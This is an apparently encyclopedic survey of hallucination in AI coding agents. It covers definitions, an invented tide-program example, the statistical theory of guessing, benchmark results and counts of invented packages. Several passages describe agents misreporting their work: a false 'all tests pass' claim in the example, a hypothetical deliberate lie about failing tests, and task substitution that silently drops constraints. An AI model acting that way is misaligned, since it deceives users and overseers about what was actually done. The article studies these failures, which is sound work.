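# Hallucination and faulty world models as an obstacle to AI coding agents

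## What coding agents do and what counts as a hallucination in code

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a programming task in a loop, running commands, reading their output and editing files until it reports that the task is finished. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Its output is fluent whether or not it is true, and a false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

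In programming, a hallucination can be an import of a package that was never published, a command that opens a file the project does not contain, or a closing message about tests that never ran. Researchers use the word for all of these and more. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarization, question answering and web browsing then each adapted it to their own task, so two published "hallucination rates" may count quite different things.

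### From language model to agent

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent made by his employer, OpenAI. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a folder's contents. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no tool call, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop he describes has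 no step that checks such a message against the files on disk.

An agent's workspace consists of the files, installed packages, running processes and services it acts on. The model has no direct access to the workspace and works only from the text of its prompt and what it learned in training. If a command printed forty lines of a ninety-line file, the other fifty are missing from the prompt. If another program changes a file after the agent has read it, the prompt still contains the old text.

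Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens (fragments of words) in the input and output of a single call, so the prompt cannot grow indefinitely. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the accumulated messages and outputs with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from that list. Researchers who study agents usually work from the trajectory, the full record of a run's commands, outputs and messages. By the end of a long run, the trajectory can contain much that is no longer in the model's context.

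### Four steps in a small repository

In an invented example, a Python program called `tidetable` prints the time, in UTC, of the next high tide at a harbour. Its repository (the project folder and its change history) contains a README, a settings file `settings.toml`, the code in `tides/report.py`, and two test files, `test_report.py` and `test_load.py`. The owner asks an agent to make the program show the tide time in the harbour's local time zone instead.

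1. The agent lists the folder and prints the README. Two years ago the README's author wrote that the harbour's time zone stands in `settings.toml` under the key `timezone`. Last spring a colleague renamed the key to `tz` and left the README alone.
2. The agent prints the first forty lines of `report.py`, finds a function `format_time` there, and reads no further. Lower down, a different function prints the times for the weekly table, also in UTC.
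3. The agent rewrites `format_time` so that it looks up `settings["timezone"]` and converts the time to that zone. It has not opened `settings.toml`.
4. The agent runs `test_report.py`. All six tests pass, because they check tide heights and never print a time.

The agent then reports, "Times now appear in local time, and all tests pass." The next time the owner starts the program, it crashes because the settings have no key called `timezone`.

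Every command in this run worked and printed accurate output. The trouble began with the README, a real document that had gone out of date, and step 3 turned its old information into code. Step 2 left the agent with an incomplete picture of `report.py`, which is not yet a false one; it becomes false once the agent assumes that `format_time` is the only place where times appear. By step 4 there was evidence about heights, which the final message treated as evidence about times. One command, to print the settings file, would have brought belief and workspace back together before the edit. ("Belief" needs no theory of machine minds here. It is shorthand for whatever the agent's next command or sentence takes for granted.)

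### Reference world, view function, conflict policy

Whether an agent hallucinated, and at which point, depends on the standard used to judge it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model receives a passage where Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarization could call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies general question answering could call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that nobody should use the word "hallucination" without first specifying three things.

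One is the *reference world*, the facts against which to judge the model's claims. Formally, it is a triple *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *H* the set of possible histories of interaction, and *R* the rules that determine which combinations of state and history are allowed. For `tidetable`, a state consists of the contents of every file, the installed packages and the running processes; the history is the owner's request and the commands so far; and the rules are the behaviour of Python and of the shell. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on this definition, fills in the triple for a Linux terminal in much the same way. A model's *world model*, by contrast, is its internal representation of some domain and of how actions change it, which may fail to match the reference world.

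The *view function* selects the part of the reference world available to the model for a given input *x*, written *V*(*W*, *x*) ⊆ *S* × *H*. In the tide example, the view consists of a list of file names, a README, forty lines of code and a report on six tests. The key `tz` is in the reference world but was never in the view.

Sources can also contradict each other, and a *conflict policy* *P* determines which one takes precedence. The README and the settings file give different names for the key. Most programmers would follow the settings file, because the program reads that file. In other conflicts, the right choice is less obvious. If the owner's request had mentioned "the `timezone` key", it would count as a slip about the file under one policy and as an order to rename the key under another.

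Together *W* and *P* yield a truth function, which marks each single claim *c* as true, false or unknown. An output *y* hallucinates if and only if at least one of the claims that a user can observe in it is false:

∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false,

where *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in *y*. A long and otherwise accurate report with a single false claim therefore counts.

In the `tidetable` example, the sentence "Times now appear in local time" is a hallucination. So is the line with `settings["timezone"]`, if code can make claims. An example from Liu and colleagues supports the view that it can. A user tells a web agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent issues a click on a button named `submit-btn`. Liu and colleagues extract from this action the false claim that such a button exists. On this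 reading, an agent's commands and code make claims through what they presuppose, and a command that presupposes something false about the workspace is a hallucinated tool call. In programming, then, a hallucination is a claim, or an assumption built into code or a command, that is false of the world the task is about and that the model presents as true.

The three-part scheme is useful mainly because each part can vary independently. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must locate a configuration file on a disk that stays the same throughout. With a full directory listing, the agent may answer correctly. With part of the listing, it may invent a path, and with an old log that contradicts the screen, it may give a different wrong path. Printing more of the disk changes the view, which would have prevented the error in the tide program, but it would do little for a model that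 misreads the right lines when they are already in its prompt.

The definition's weak spot is extracting claims from prose, and the 2026 paper on the definition leaves the method to whoever designs the evaluation. "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and the second falls outside the framework unless it is stated in a form that facts could refute, such as "X is 70% likely". By this standard, an agent could keep its messages free of hallucination by writing "this should now work" at the end of every task, even if the program was still broken.

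### Wrong code and ungrounded code

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) defines a *code hallucination* as code that introduces an entity, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold. It defines a *code error* as a defect in an otherwise grounded program: the task is solvable and the algorithm and functions exist, but the implementation is wrong. Most software faults do not involve anything made up.

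They propose distinguishing code errors from hallucinations by asking whether an imaginary "perfect debugger" could repair the program while keeping the packages, algorithms and claims it relies on. If it could, the fault is a code error. A quicksort with a wrong partition bound is a code error, because quicksort is a real algorithm and only the boundary condition needs repair. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the import has to be removed. Their other example of a hallucination is a program that falsely claims to factor numbers in polynomial time using the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough", a method that does not exist. In the tide program, subtracting the UTC offset instead of adding it would be a code error.

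The line with `settings["timezone"]` is closer to a borderline case. A programmer with the settings file open could fix it in seconds by changing one word. But that word referred to a setting that did not exist, so the fix changes what the code assumes, and the error counts as a hallucination under the test however quick the fix is.

The test is harder to apply to typing slips. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction, calling `pritn("Hello")` a mistake and a confident call to `calculateSquareRoot()`, when the library has no such function, a hallucination. But `pritn` doesn't exist either. (Gao and colleagues describe it as a syntax slip, but Python parses the line and fails only when it finds no function of that name.) The difference is that `pritn` misspells a function that exists, while the call to `calculateSquareRoot()`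 comes from a wrong expectation about the library. To tell them apart, the perfect debugger needs to know what the code was meant to call, which the text of a program does not always show.

When a task is solvable, a failed test may mean either a bug or a fabrication. To avoid this ambiguity, Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody can satisfy, so any attempt at a solution is ungrounded. The 17 open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) attempted a solution in 54% of responses. Each response that counts as a hallucination is then labeled on three dimensions.

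Hallucinations in code differ in the kind of truth they violate. An absolute hallucination contradicts something that is true in every language and library at all times, such as a program that decides whether any other program will halt, or a lossless compressor that shrinks every input. A relative hallucination, such as a nonexistent module, compiler flag or version, is false now but could in principle become true. False beliefs about a workspace are an extreme case of relative hallucination. For example, an agent may use the key `timezone`, which was right until last spring and which a colleague could make right again tomorrow. An invented package can also become real if an attacker publishes something harmful under its name.

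Hallucinations in code can be labelled by the earliest stage at which the tools that parse, install, compile and run code would report an error. Syntactic hallucinations do not parse. Semantic hallucinations parse, but they install, import or call something that does not exist. Factual hallucinations are false statements in comments, names or the accompanying prose, and the code can still compile and run. The bad settings key comes closest to a semantic hallucination, although Python raises an error only when it runs the line. The agent's closing sentence about local time is a factual hallucination, which a compiler does not check.

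Four labels describe how the model behaves. In confident fabrication, it writes complete code with no caveat. In hedged compliance, it warns that the package may not exist or the task may be impossible, then writes the code anyway. In task substitution, it solves a different problem or drops an inconvenient constraint without saying so. Degenerate output covers code skeletons, repeated text and responses with no answer.

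Dasu and colleagues rank a hallucination as more severe the harder it is to detect and fix, which puts confident fabrication and factual falsehoods at the top. A language model labelled the responses, and one author labelled 138 of them by hand as a check. After a second look at every disagreement, the model and the author agreed on whether a response was a hallucination in 94% of cases. They agreed on the behaviour label in only 67% of the 42 responses that both had called hallucinations. Most disagreements over whether a response was a hallucination involved an invented function in a real package, such as `Jose.JWS.sign` in `jose`.

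### Hard cases

*A function that the latest version no longer has.* Suppose `tidetable` draws its charts with a library whose newest release removed a function that was common in the model's training data. The same call to that function is correct if the workspace has the old release installed and a hallucination if it has the new one. Liu and colleagues' reference world therefore has to specify the version, and an automatic checker that uses only the newest documentation would wrongly reject correct code in an old project. The definitions mostly differ in how they classify such errors. Gao and colleagues give the reverse example of a function that the installed version does not have yet, `torch.compile` in a PyTorch release before 2.0. They classify it as a compatibility problem, meaning that the code is sound in itself but fails in its environment. In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues use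 the term "version/API hallucination" when a model relies on what it learned about an interface in training instead of the behaviour the terminal has just shown.

*A real function credited with behaviour it lacks.* Python's `datetime` objects have a method `replace`, which can attach a time zone without changing the clock time, and a method `astimezone`, which converts between time zones. If an agent uses `replace` on a UTC time under the comment "convert to local time", the program runs without errors but prints UTC hours labelled as local ones. A perfect debugger would swap one real method for another, which suggests a code error. Dasu and colleagues classify the wrong choice of a real function as an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output describes behaviour the function does not have. The comment can therefore change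 the classification, which may seem less arbitrary given that the next programmer may rely on the comment without checking the code.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define hallucination more narrowly, as code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed. They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to errors of grammar. In practice they count four kinds of Python error: a missing attribute, a failed import, a wrong type and a missing module. This count is easy to automate, but it would miss everything that went wrong in the tide program. The misuse of `replace` triggers none of the four errors, and `settings["timezone"]` raises a fifth kind, which they don't count even though they list the context a user provides among the facts that a model can violate.

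An agent can make a correct claim without checking it. The agent reported that all tests pass after running one test file of two. If the tests in the other file would also have passed, the claim is true, and by the formal definition there is no hallucination. *HalluWorld*, the benchmark from the same group, scores such cases differently. The right answer to some of its questions is "cannot determine", and a model that gives a definite answer to one of them commits what Liu and colleagues call an "uncertainty overclaim". This counts as a hallucination even if the answer happens to match what is on the disk. The definition and the benchmark are consistent if giving a definite answer also implies that the evidence settles the question. Gao and colleagues also lean toward counting such cases, since their definition includes elements that the context does not support. One of their examples is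 code that writes to `/tmp/output.txt` without checking that the directory exists, although it does on most Unix machines.

It seems better to treat falsity and lack of support as separate problems. A lucky guess does no damage to today's program, but the agent should still have abstained, that is, said that it did not know or that the evidence did not settle the matter. The same habit of asserting without looking produced both the true sentence about the tests and the false settings key.

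Now suppose a test fails, the test output plainly shows the failure, and the agent deliberately lies by reporting that all tests pass. This is a hallucination under the formal definition of Liu and colleagues, because the agent's report contains a false claim. Later in the same paper, however, they reserve the term for incorrect beliefs about the reference world. They exclude "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because training or the prompt pushed it to. The two accounts conflict when an agent lies, because the formal definition depends only on what the output states, while the later discussion depends on the belief behind it.

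A trajectory can show whether the contrary evidence was in the prompt, but not, by itself, whether the model registered that evidence, overlooked it, or lost it when the harness compacted the conversation. Calling the report a lie requires more evidence, such as a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer) that acknowledges the failed test. Without that, "false completion report" is the safer term, since it covers any statement by an agent that it did, tested or finished something when it did not. The cause matters because better access to the workspace can correct a false belief, but there is no reason to expect it to stop a model from misreporting what it has already read correctly.

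An agent can make a bad plan from true beliefs. Suppose it finds that eleven functions print times and edits all eleven by hand, where one shared conversion function would have done. It has asserted nothing false, but the program will be harder to maintain. Liu and colleagues call this a planning error. If the agent had ignored the request and tidied the README, they would call that a failure to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues' broader category of faithfulness includes a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, and a slow algorithm in a task where speed was critical. On the stricter view, the bubble sort is a hallucination only if the agent presents it as a merge sort.

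The distinction between a bad plan and a false belief is not sharp, because plans include predictions. If the agent edited the eleven functions by hand because it thought there were no others, and a twelfth was in a folder it never opened, the apparent poor judgement was a false belief about the workspace.

Such differences in definition change the published numbers. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that earlier work by Tian and colleagues counts plausible code as hallucinated if it fails to run or to meet its requirements, which includes ordinary bugs. Dasu and colleagues count a model as hallucinating, under the category of degenerate output, when it uses up its output budget without returning an answer. The definition used by Liu and colleagues excludes this case because the model has made no claim.

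The owner of `tidetable` has a more practical concern, which is whether anyone would notice the errors. The wrong key would have raised an error the first time anyone ran the program on real settings, and an agent can run programs, read the error and try again. The weekly table, still in UTC, would have kept printing without an error. Whether failures like these limit what agents can be trusted to program depends on how often current models produce them, how many the agent finds by running its code, and how much harm the rest do before somebody notices.

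## Why a fluent model states false facts

A language model writing Python almost never misspells `import`, but the package name that follows may be one that nobody has published. Python's syntax follows a small set of rules, and every program in the training data illustrates them, so a model can apply them to new programs. Package names follow no such rules. For example, programmers install a popular library for reading web pages as `beautifulsoup4` and import it as `bs4`. A programmer who had never come across the library could not work out either name from what it does, but could easily make up a name that sounds right.

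Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build a theory on this difference. Three of the four work at OpenAI. Their usual example of an arbitrary fact is a birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They explain separately how the first stage of training leads to such errors and why later training doesn't stop them.

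### Generating text and judging it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a base model learns to assign probabilities to text, giving high probability to text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model would generate falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their proof relates writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

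The set of all plausible statements splits into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. (This *V* is unrelated to the view function in the definition of hallucination.) The training text has a distribution *p*, which assigns no probability to errors. The base model has its own distribution *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* assigns to *E*.

Now set a yes-or-no test, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half the items are valid statements drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test without further training: label a statement valid if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. The share of items that this procedure gets wrong is err_iiv. For every base model,

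err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the procedure labels valid and the total that the training distribution gives them.

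To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 programming jobs, each with one real package that does it and 100 plausible names that belong to no package. Then |*V*| is 1,000, |*E*| is 100,000 and their ratio is 0.01. Programmers write about all the jobs equally often, but the training sample happened to miss 200 of them. For the 800 jobs in the sample, the model has learned the right name. For the other 200, it has learned only that some name belongs there, so it spreads its probability evenly over the 101 candidates.

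Each of those candidates gets a probability just below 1/100,000, and the procedure labels them all errors. This is correct for the invented names but wrong for the 200 real ones, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model and the training distribution both put 80% of their probability on the 800 familiar names, so δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.1 − 0.01 − 0 = 0.19. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 0.198, because it is given an unfamiliar job 20% of the time and picks a wrong name in 100 of 101 of those cases.

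A model can avoid errors by being worse at predicting text. It could answer "I don't know" for the 200 unfamiliar jobs and never be wrong. But the training text in this example never contains "I don't know", so the model would be putting 20% of its probability where the text puts none. This raises δ to 0.2, and the bound falls below zero, where it no longer rules anything out. A model that recited only the 800 names it had seen would avoid errors in the same way.

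Pretraining works against that escape because it minimizes a loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, which is lowest when the model's distribution matches the text. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* has size δ. If δ is not zero, either slightly raising or slightly lowering *s* would lower the loss, and training should make that change if the model is flexible enough.

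There is some evidence that base models are well calibrated. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, the base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match is worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint the plots in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but point out that their theorem requires a different kind of calibration, over the facts in freely generated text.

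### Facts that appear once

Turning the bound into a number requires knowing how many facts the training data leaves out. The classical Good–Turing estimate uses the share of things seen exactly once as a stand-in for the share not yet seen. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in her log only once, then about 20% of her next sightings should be of species she has not logged. Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to facts in training data, and the 2025 paper extends their result to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know".

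The extended version assumes arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one right answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independent of every other prompt. Among *N* training examples, let sr be the share whose prompt appears exactly once with a real answer. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.

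Suppose the training data contains 10 million passages that name the package for some job, and in 2 million of them the job appears nowhere else in the data, so sr is 20%. Suppose also that every job has at least 10,000 plausible wrong names, which makes the term 2/*m* negligible. The sampling term (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* is 4.2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model must then name a nonexistent or wrong package in at least 15.8% of its answers. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would make such errors in at most 20.4% of its answers. With only 1 million passages and the same sr, the sampling term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

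In the proof, the model gets wrong the jobs that the training data never mentioned. The 2 million single mentions matter because their number indicates how many more of these jobs exist. The model may remember every single mention perfectly, so the proof does not claim that models forget whatever they have read only once.

Repetition in the training text therefore matters a good deal. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references to published articles, because authors advertise their work and a typical title appears in many places. Models invent references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. Much the same should hold for the names of well-known packages, which recur in documentation and import lines. The settings key `tz` in the `tidetable` repository, by contrast, is as arbitrary as a birthday, and if the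 repository is private, public training text doesn't contain it.

In the theory, missing facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contains everything needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, since models process text in fragments such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training data, which in programming could come from a tutorial for an old release. They do worse on prompts unlike anything in that data, which could include questions about a library published after training.

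### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers train a base model further before releasing it. This post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. They argue that models still guess confidently because of how the field scores them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, and a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

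Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40, gets 10 right by luck and scores 70. A developer who picked models by this score would pick the second, even though it gave 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale, gives partial credit at best. SWE-bench, one of the nine, runs tests on models' repairs of real faults in public software projects. An agent scores zero whether it reports that it could not find the fault or submits a broken repair with a confident explanation.

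Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of every question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*)·*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would make guessing pay from a confidence of two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure should abstain, since answering would earn it 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. At 80% it should answer, for an expected 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Under these rules the cautious model in the example above keeps its 60 points, and the guesser ends at 70 − 90 = −20.

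Other researchers had penalized wrong answers before, mostly in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because they expect developers to keep optimizing for those. They also want the prompt to state the confidence threshold, *t*, above which a model should answer. If the threshold is hidden, a model has to balance caution against coverage without knowing the penalty for errors, and no model that ever errs will be best under every penalty. When the prompt states *t*, answering only when confidence exceeds it is the best policy for any value of *t*.

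### Where the theory is weak

The bound on facts seen once applies to base models, but the coding agents people use have all been post-trained. The bound therefore explains where the tendency comes from but can't predict how often a finished product will invent something. It also assumes that answers are random, which is less true of package names than of birthdays. Add-ons for the web framework Django, for example, often have names that begin with `django-`, so a guess that follows this convention is more likely than chance to be right, and more believable if it's wrong.

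Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some writers have concluded from theoretical results that it is. Their counterexample is a system with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it couldn't do a programmer's work. They also cite theoretical work by others in which a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The more realistic question is how much useful output a model gives up to avoid falsehoods.

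Looking things up changes the problem more than abstaining does. Kalai and Vempala note that no clear statistical argument requires a model to contradict a document in its context, since the document can expose the error. A coding agent often has the relevant document in its context, or could get it with one command. Kalai and colleagues warn that search doesn't fully solve the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

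Kalai and colleagues' formal definition of an error also leaves out much of agentic programming. It judges a response by the prompt and the response alone, and they list hidden context as something their framework does not handle. The tide program's line with `settings["timezone"]` would have been correct, for the same prompt, in a project where nobody had renamed the key. The theory is a reasonable analogy for such errors, but its bound does not apply to them.

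The argument about grading has weaker support than the theorems. A model that maximizes a right-or-wrong score should never abstain, but a survey of ten benchmarks can't establish whether this accounts for most of the guessing in released models. A direct test would train the same base model under both kinds of scoring and compare the results. Liu and colleagues do not count such incentive errors as hallucinations, so by their definition this half of the theory explains something else, although the user gets a false answer either way.

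### How often current models guess

Scores from late 2026 show that models differ enormously in how they behave when they don't know. The company Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, runs a benchmark that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves abstentions unpunished. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers factual recall in six fields, one of them software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

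wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or declined. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. Another answers 90 correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines 2. Its rate is 8/10, or 80%, although it made fewer false statements and only 8 of its 98 answers were false.

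Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on the board, with 68% of answers right. Its net score is 46. If that is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is then nearly 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The same arithmetic gives it about 59% right and between 4% and 5% wrong, which is about a fifth as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1.

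The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which fits its net score better than its hallucination rate. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly. A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. On an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

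Version 1.1 dropped the questions that had become too easy, so results on the earlier questions are not directly comparable, but they do show how hallucination rates have moved. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis later reported that GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, with 57% right and a net score of 20, which implies a rate of about 86%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and was 4 points more accurate. The gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop, so Astra must have declined to answer far more often when it didn't know. This would be expected if training affects how often a model guesses, but one can't tell from the scores what OpenAI changed.

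Newer models are not always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 scored higher overall than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. OpenAI measured a similar step backwards in GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which it updated on 29 October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), citing an addendum to the model's system card (the technical report that a developer publishes with a model), reports that the updated version makes more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still makes fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text.

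These scores don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's releases.

A recall test indicates what a model tends to do when it lacks a fact, but it is a much weaker guide to how many false facts end up in a coding agent's code. Measuring how often models invent packages, or abstain when terminal output leaves a question open, requires separate tests. An agent that is unsure of a package's name can query the public package index in a second or two. But a model that tends to answer when it doesn't know may write the import without checking.

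## Invented packages, functions and versions

Invented packages are the easiest hallucinations in code to count, because anyone can look up a package's name in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented functions, compiler flags and version numbers arise in similar ways, but no single list covers them all.

### The first large count

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The rest were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of widely used packages.

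Identifying the packages a piece of code needs is hard because an import line names a module, and the package that supplies it may have a different name. For example, the module `bs4` comes from the package `beautifulsoup4`. Install commands do name packages, but only 7% of the output contained them. Spracklen and colleagues therefore also showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required, then asked which packages the original task required. They checked every name against the PyPI and npm package lists from January 2024.

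The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all of them versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

Many of the invented names recurred when the same prompt was run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A name that returns every time is evidently the model's most likely answer to that prompt, and restricting the models to their more probable words did not lower the rate of invented names.

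The models often had some of the information needed to avoid the error. When asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. Letting a model revise its answer after such a check helped only a little, reducing DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 13.0%. Further training on answers with valid packages reduced the rate to 2.7%, but the share of short programming problems the model solved on a standard test fell from 51% to 25%.

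Newer models have since replaced all 16, so these rates are history.

### The same prompts in 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on the same prompts in April 2026. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Haiku to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier, at 4.8% of mentions. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of each model's responses contained at least one invented name.

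By these figures, the best rate after two years of progress was no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. But the comparison is loose. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for lists of packages, while Churilov took his from install commands and import lines. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better. GPT-5.4-mini, which ran with minimal reasoning, returned no usable code for 32% of prompts. All five models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and none of them could look anything up.

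Published rates also depend on how carefully the researcher identifies real packages. Churilov's first versions reported higher rates, which fell by about a fifth when he checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. The largest group of false alarms consisted of correct import lines whose module and package names differ. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the effect of a similar mistake, counting Python's standard library modules as inventions. These modules come with the language and need no entry on PyPI. Counting them would have raised the average Python rate of the study's eight models, which include small open ones, from 24.7% to 32.3%.

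All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of these are one character away from the name of a real package. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), however, used prompts from real conversations with chatbots and found that newer models invent fewer packages and mostly make one-off mistakes. The prompts may account for some of the difference, because every model in Churilov's data invented more packages on tasks written by a language model than on Stack Overflow questions.

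### Requests for things that do not exist

In these counts, the model invents the false name. Dasu and colleagues instead put the impossible element in the request. Each of their 270 handwritten requests comes with a note explaining why it cannot be satisfied. Some ask for an algorithm that would violate a mathematical result or for a program that meets contradictory requirements. Others name a package, function, compiler flag or version that does not exist. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language and altered versions of classic problems.

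The benchmark also has 91 control tasks, which are solvable versions of the impossible requests. In one pair, a real package replaces an invented one. A model that refused everything would do well on the impossible requests but fail the controls.

The researchers collected 6,137 responses from 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response, using the request and the note, as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. In the hand-labelled sample of 138, it identified all 41 refusals and 42 of the 45 hallucinations, but labelled five correct answers as hallucinations. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researcher who settled disagreements could see its labels.

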